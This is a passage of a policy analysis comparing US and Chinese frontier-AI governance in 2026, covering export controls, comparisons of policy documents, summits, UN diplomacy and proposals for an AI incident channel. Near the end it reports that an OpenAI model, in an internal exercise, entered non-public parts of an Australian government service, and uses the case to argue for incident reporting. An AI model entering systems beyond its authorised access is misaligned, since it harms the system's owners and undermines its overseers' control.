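Both governments turned to export controls on frontier models within about four months of each other, but their answers to the four questions differ in some unexpected ways.

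| Question | Commerce's letter, June 2026 | China's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What tool? | A private letter requiring a licence for any foreigner's access to two named models | A public list of technologies, with bans on some exports and licences for others |
| Who decides? | The commerce secretary, under the 2018 act | The commerce and science ministries, under the Foreign Trade Law |
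| Who can refuse or overturn it? | A court, on narrow grounds, or Congress | The ministry on review, or a court |
| What is it for? | Officially, keeping cyber capabilities from foreigners | Preventing misuse and keeping some advanced technology in Chinese hands |

The American process was more arbitrary. Lutnick acted against one company without publishing his reasons or a standard that others could follow, so in June other American developers could only guess whether their models would be next. The Chinese ministries consulted major companies, then published a draft with numerical triggers and took comments for a month. A Chinese developer reading the draft in October could tell which transfers would need permission.

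Anthropic does not object to the government having this power. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a frontier model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should write those standards into law if the government is going to block and allow models.

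Chinese exporters may have an easier route to court on paper. China's regulations on technology exports allow a company to seek a review of a licence decision or sue over it, while the American act bars most ordinary lawsuits. In practice, the Chinese right is of little use against a decision the leadership cares about, because the courts do not claim to be independent of the Party. American judges can rule against the president, but only if a case reaches them in time. Anthropic complied within hours, and the only lawsuit Mayer Brown records came from a customer.

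Refusals made before any formal order are harder to compare between the two countries. On Sacks's account, Anthropic turned down the government's request and lost both models as a result. Nobody outside the Chinese talks knows whether Alibaba or ByteDance refused anything, but the final draft did not restrict their online services, which is presumably what they wanted. Private bargaining may have protected them better than a public refusal protected Anthropic.

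On the 0-to-2 scale used for other rules, both countries scored 0 for limits on foreigners' access to frontier models on 1 June. In mid-June the United States scored 2 and China 0. By early December the United States scored 1, for the voluntary scheme under the June order. China scored 2 if registration counts as a binding limit, a gap of 1. If registration counts as 1, because it makes companies report an export without stopping it, there is no gap, as on 1 June. Neither way of scoring shows convergence since 1 June. Washington had already withdrawn its letter when Beijing published its draft, so the two governments never used the tool at the same time.

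### Shock, rivalry or copying?

New cyber capabilities would explain the timing of both governments' moves. Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April 2026, and the American order followed in June. The Chinese talks also began in June, at about the time China had its own model worth controlling. By early July, according to RANE, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was almost as good as Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. The ministry's explanation also starts with malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure.

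This cause can't explain everything in the draft, which also covers solar panels. It also doesn't explain why both governments aimed their controls at foreigners, since criminals at home can misuse a model as easily as criminals abroad. One possible reason is concern about a foreign rival. Another is that export law was the most convenient power available. Washington had no statute for licensing models, so the Commerce Department relied on a kind of letter it already used to block chip sales. Beijing added AI to a catalogue it had been revising since 2001. If the second reason is right, the two governments used similar tools in 2026 partly because both already had export control systems.

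Rivalry explains China's action better than it explains America's. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting, presents the proposals as an attempt to protect technology that matters in the competition with Washington. The ministry denied that it was targeting any country, though it would probably deny this either way. It has also used the catalogue this way before. In August 2020, weeks after Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the ministry added recommendation algorithms to the catalogue, which gave Beijing a say over the sale.

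In the American case, the immediate cause was a warning from a company in the United States, and the letter treated Canadians the same as Chinese citizens. The US government was also letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, which would help Chinese companies train better models. These choices suggest that Chinese AI was not the government's main worry, though it is quite possible that different officials in this administration were pursuing different policies.

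There are also signs that China copied foreign rules. The ministry acknowledged that China had "referred to common international practice" and noted that other major economies have export controls. The 10²⁶ figure and the lenient treatment of open models both match the abandoned American rule of 2025. A ministry starting from scratch could just as easily have chosen 10²⁵, the figure in the EU's AI Act. The drafters probably at least looked at the American figure, although round numbers are popular and engineers in both countries read the same papers. The other triggers have no American precedent, but the EU act lists parameters and benchmark results among the factors officials may consider when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, so the drafters may have borrowed from it too.

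Commerce's June letter cut off online access, whereas the Chinese draft controls the transfer of the technology and does not restrict online access. Beijing may even have learned from the American episode what to avoid. Chinese developers were trying to win foreign businesses with lower prices, and a promise of continued online access became more valuable to those businesses after they saw two leading American models disappear overnight.

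Another similarity is easier export licensing for friendly countries, which could have come from rivalry or imitation. Xinhua reports that Beijing will make technology exports easier among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes. Fudan's researchers had criticised Washington for tying access to chips to political alignment, and Beijing's offer does something similar with Chinese AI.

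Of the three causes, cyber capabilities best explain why both governments acted in 2026, but the form of the controls owes more to the laws each government already had and, in China, probably to foreign examples. The dates can't fully separate these causes, because reports say only that the Chinese talks began in June, not whether they began before or after Lutnick's letter. A Chinese draft from May would show that the letter did not prompt the controls, while one from July that discussed Anthropic's lost customers would be good evidence that the letter influenced them.

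## Official documents and agreements between the two governments

Both governments publish strategies, orders, standards and summit statements, and many of these use the same words. Researchers who have compared them disagree about how significant the shared wording is. Internal drafts would be the best evidence of what worried officials in Beijing and Washington in the summer of 2026, but outsiders have not seen them.

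### Three comparisons of policy documents

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for subjects the two countries could usefully discuss. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments and companies, read them in the original languages, and marked 430 passages about a risk from AI or a way of governing it. Two researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic and settled disagreements by discussion.

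The study found at least moderate overlap on seven of eight risks, with privacy the exception. The countries agreed less about how to address them. Of the 12 approaches in its summary, two had strong overlap: using AI to improve safety, and bringing companies, experts and the public together. Five had moderate overlap, including testing, labelling and registration. The other five, including legal liability and risk assessments, had weak overlap.

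However, the Chinese and American passages came from quite different sources. Companies wrote 115 of the 241 Chinese passages but only 22 of the 189 American ones. The US executive branch supplied 85% of the American passages, many of them from Biden's 2023 executive order. To some extent, Siddiqui and colleagues compared white papers from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent with an order that no longer applies. They also left out the American states, so a repeat of their study would miss California's SB 53.

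Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, studied which words occur close together in American, Chinese and EU policy texts from 2023 to 2025. Their software moved a window of 15 words through each text and recorded which terms shared a window. It scored each pair with a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

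Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. A score of 0 means the terms occur together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always occur together. Suppose "safety" is in 10% of windows, "robustness" is in 2%, and both are in 1%. Chance alone would put them together in 0.2%, so they occur together five times as often as expected, and the score is ln 5 / −ln 0.01, or about 0.35.

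In the American texts, "safety" was most closely associated with "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34). In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, the usual translation of "safety", was closest to "stability" (0.24). "Evaluation" and "rights" were just behind, and "filing" was also near the top. Guo and Zhang conclude that the governments are regulating different things under the same name, and that technical adjustments can't make their rules match.

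The American half of this result is fragile. A word that appears once falls inside 15 successive windows, and "robustness" was in only 15 windows, 14 of which also contained "safety". The strongest American association therefore seems to come from a single place where the two words were next to each other. "Reliability" also seems to appear only once. The Chinese result is better supported, since "stability" appears about nine times, nearly always close to *anquan*.

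According to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026), a study in the *Journal of Comparative Policy Analysis* compared four leading AI regions (California, Virginia, Beijing and Guangdong) with four less developed ones (Montana, South Dakota, Qinghai and Ningxia). Lin Zhu and three colleagues analysed 200 official documents from 2016 to July 2024. They read the documents for goals and methods, and used software to find recurring terms and institutions mentioned together.

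The national strategies differed, with companies leading in the United States and the state leading in China. The local documents were much more alike. California and Guangdong both wanted to attract talent and tie universities to industry, while Montana and Qinghai both wrote modest, general plans. The researchers concluded that wealth and technical capacity matter more than the political system.

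That conclusion is plausible for economic development, the main subject of these local policies. A governor and a Party secretary can both want a research park, but they might still respond differently to a company's refusal. Eight regions are also very few for separating the effect of wealth from that of politics. The school calls the result convergence, but it reports only that the policies are similar, not that they have become more similar over time.

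The three studies measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Siddiqui and colleagues counted a topic as shared if both countries wrote about it in similar terms, Guo and Zhang looked at the surrounding words, and the local study mostly covered growth. The countries' texts are most alike on how to benefit from AI and which technical faults to worry about, and least alike on what the state should do to companies. Newer documents fit this pattern. Just Security compared the two governments' AI action plans of July 2025 and found a common interest in open models and in promoting AI exports.

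### What "safety" means in each language

*Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the title of a single Chinese standard can be translated with either word. Guo and Zhang compared *anquan* with "safety" alone, so some of the difference they found may come from the languages. A fairer test would compare *anquan* with "safety" and "security" combined in the American texts.

Translation doesn't explain every difference between the two governments' documents. Siddiqui and colleagues report that a benchmark from a Chinese government think tank placed hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. They compare this with Biden's order, which addressed how much AI would help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, beyond what they could already find on the internet.

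Both governments would call their test a safety test, but a model could pass one and fail the other. A model that repeats a dangerous recipe from public textbooks has produced banned content but added little to anyone's ability. A content filter may miss a model's help with a chemist's failing experiment if the model never names a banned substance, even though that help could matter a great deal.

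The think tank later renamed its category "red lines", and Siddiqui and colleagues saw the two countries' tests becoming more alike. Meanwhile, American officials were moving away from the word "safety". In February 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and that June the US AI Safety Institute dropped "Safety" from its name but kept testing models. Counting uses of the word would therefore be misleading, and comparing what makes a model fail each country's tests is more informative.

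### The summits of 2026

The Biden administration held one round of official AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

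Former American officials and Chinese commentators explained Washington's interest in the talks differently, but in both explanations the reason was its rivalry with China. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that the former officials expected the United States to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. The Chinese commentators thought the Trump administration feared it was losing the race, according to Asia Times (2026).

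Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade negotiations in New York on 20 September, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism. Both men are senior enough to make commitments, but neither runs an agency that tests models. Discussing AI in trade negotiations also makes it easier to exchange an AI safeguard for a tariff cut.

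Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two countries had agreed to establish an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, with the next round of the dialogue in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Xinhua reported that a Chinese spokesman continued to call it AI two days later. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes other differences between the Chinese and American accounts.

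| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Agenda | Checks on advanced systems before release, human authority over important decisions, and incident alerts | An exchange of views on risks and benefits |
| Incident channel | Prompt warning of serious incidents involving either side's models | Communication about AI-related incidents |

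The American agenda comes from Bessent's later remarks, so the table partly compares an official's hopes with an agreed summary. A more detailed Chinese agenda appeared in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. It proposed a shared definition of major risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a larger role for other countries. The American agenda also included incident reporting.

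It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 8 October, a reporter asked a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman for a date, and she told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to Beijing Daily. Neither government had announced a date by 17 November, two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. On 24 November, Abiri still wrote in Caixin that the next dialogue was due that month. No public report of a separate session had appeared by early December, so officials may have met privately, treated the leaders' meeting as a substitute, or not met in November as planned.

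The clearest result from Shenzhen is the leaders' agreement, as Bessent described it to CNBC, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers much more than the nuclear agreement of 2024, but it may require less in each case, because a human can be involved without being in control, as when an officer approves a computer's targets every few seconds. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from a news aggregator, also reported an agreement on basic safety limits, but that phrase is too vague for a developer to comply with.

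Trump and Xi did not settle their dispute over AI chips, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that Washington had imposed new restrictions on chip sales around the time of the meeting.

### Changing places at the United Nations

In 2023 and 2024 the United States led much of the diplomacy on AI safety. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States proposed and China co-sponsored. China did not join the governments' statement at the Seoul summit that May, although the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the companies' pledges there. In July the United States in turn co-sponsored a Chinese resolution at the UN on helping poorer countries to build AI capacity.

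The two governments then diverged. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the joint declaration and the United States refused. That July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters provisionally in Shanghai. In September, White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the members of a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

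In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi again called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI. In July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, according to Asia Times.

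On a scale where a government scores 2 for leading an effort at the UN, 1 for joining and 0 for opposing, the United States fell from 2 in March 2024 to 0 in 2026, while China rose from 1 to 2. The gap between them therefore grew from 1 to 2. If the United States had fallen only to 1, the gap would have stayed at 1 even though the two countries had switched roles as leader and follower. The gap formula, |U − C|, can't detect that switch, which is a reason to report both scores.

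The two governments have also swapped positions less completely than their votes suggest. China was already promoting its own Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and the Trump administration objects to global bodies but will negotiate with Beijing directly. China supports the UN, but nothing in its public proposals would let a foreign inspector test a Chinese model or overrule the CAC. While the proposals stay that general, Beijing can favour global governance without giving up much, and it gains standing with countries that want cheaper access to AI.

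### Cooperation without convergence

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy missiles, and could count them, without a common idea of freedom or property. This is a counterexample to Guo and Zhang's argument, which implies that governments which regulate different things will struggle to coordinate. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, signed in December 1987, required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 by the 1991 deadline, of which 1,846 were Soviet.

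Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and sites, and inspectors checked the lists and watched the missiles and launchers being destroyed. Each side could then make 185 short-notice inspections, 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Once inspectors had named a site, the hosts had nine hours to get them there. For 13 years, American inspectors also watched the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and inspectors from the other side watched the gates of one at Magna in Utah. Both governments promised not to hide their missiles from satellites.

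Moscow had refused inspections like these for decades and accepted them only when Mikhail Gorbachev was opening up the Soviet system. A supporter of convergence can fairly object that intrusive verification may therefore need some political change. But Leonid Brezhnev, who was no reformer, had signed limits on long-range missiles in 1972 that each side checked mainly by satellite. The two governments could cooperate before their systems began to change, as long as neither had to admit the other's inspectors.

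AI is harder to inspect than missiles. Missiles are bulky, but someone can secretly copy a model's weights and keep the copy after inspectors watch the original being deleted. Inspectors could count chips in large data centres, but neither government has proposed allowing this. The 1987 treaty is therefore better evidence that different kinds of government can cooperate than that they could verify a limit on AI.

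An incident channel requires much less. EconoTimes points out that neither government has said publicly who will staff it, what will count as an incident or what should happen after a warning. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

OpenAI said that in June 2026, during an internal exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, security staff there would have seen an American company's computers inside a government system and could have mistaken the accident for espionage. A prompt warning could have helped, but only if officials in Beijing believed it. To convince them, OpenAI might have had to share records of what the model did.

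The trigger for reporting should therefore describe an event, such as a model entering another country's systems without permission, and avoid words like "safety" or "stability". If the trigger covered any AI incident that threatens public order, Beijing could treat a viral deepfake as reportable, and Washington would be helping to police speech. Yuyuan Tantian also calls for reporting deadlines and consequences for governments that miss them.

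The warning also has to reach the government before the government can pass it on. Suppose that a developer notices a serious incident 70% of the time, tells its government within a day in 60% of those cases, that officials warn the other country in 80% of the cases they hear about, and that the other country receives and believes 70% of the warnings. The chance that a warning works is then

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

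If the other country received and believed every warning, the chance would rise to about 0.34. If every developer told its government within a day, it would rise to about 0.39. These figures are invented, but they show why domestic reporting rules could matter more than communication between the two governments. Neither national government yet has a general requirement for developers to report AI incidents.

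The two governments could fill this gap in different ways. Congress could require reports by statute, while the CAC could order them directly. American developers might hold back reports because they fear lawsuits, and Chinese officials because they fear their superiors, so each country would need its own protection for people who report early. The offices that exchange information could also be in different kinds of agencies. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged notifications under the 1987 treaty through an American centre in the State Department and a Soviet one in the Defence Ministry, both staffed day and night.

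Those centres also exchanged routine messages, which kept the line in use when relations were bad. Crisis lines between Washington and Beijing have a poorer record. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined a call from the US defence secretary to his Chinese counterpart. If technical staff regularly exchanged test alerts, each government would at least know before an emergency whether the other responds.
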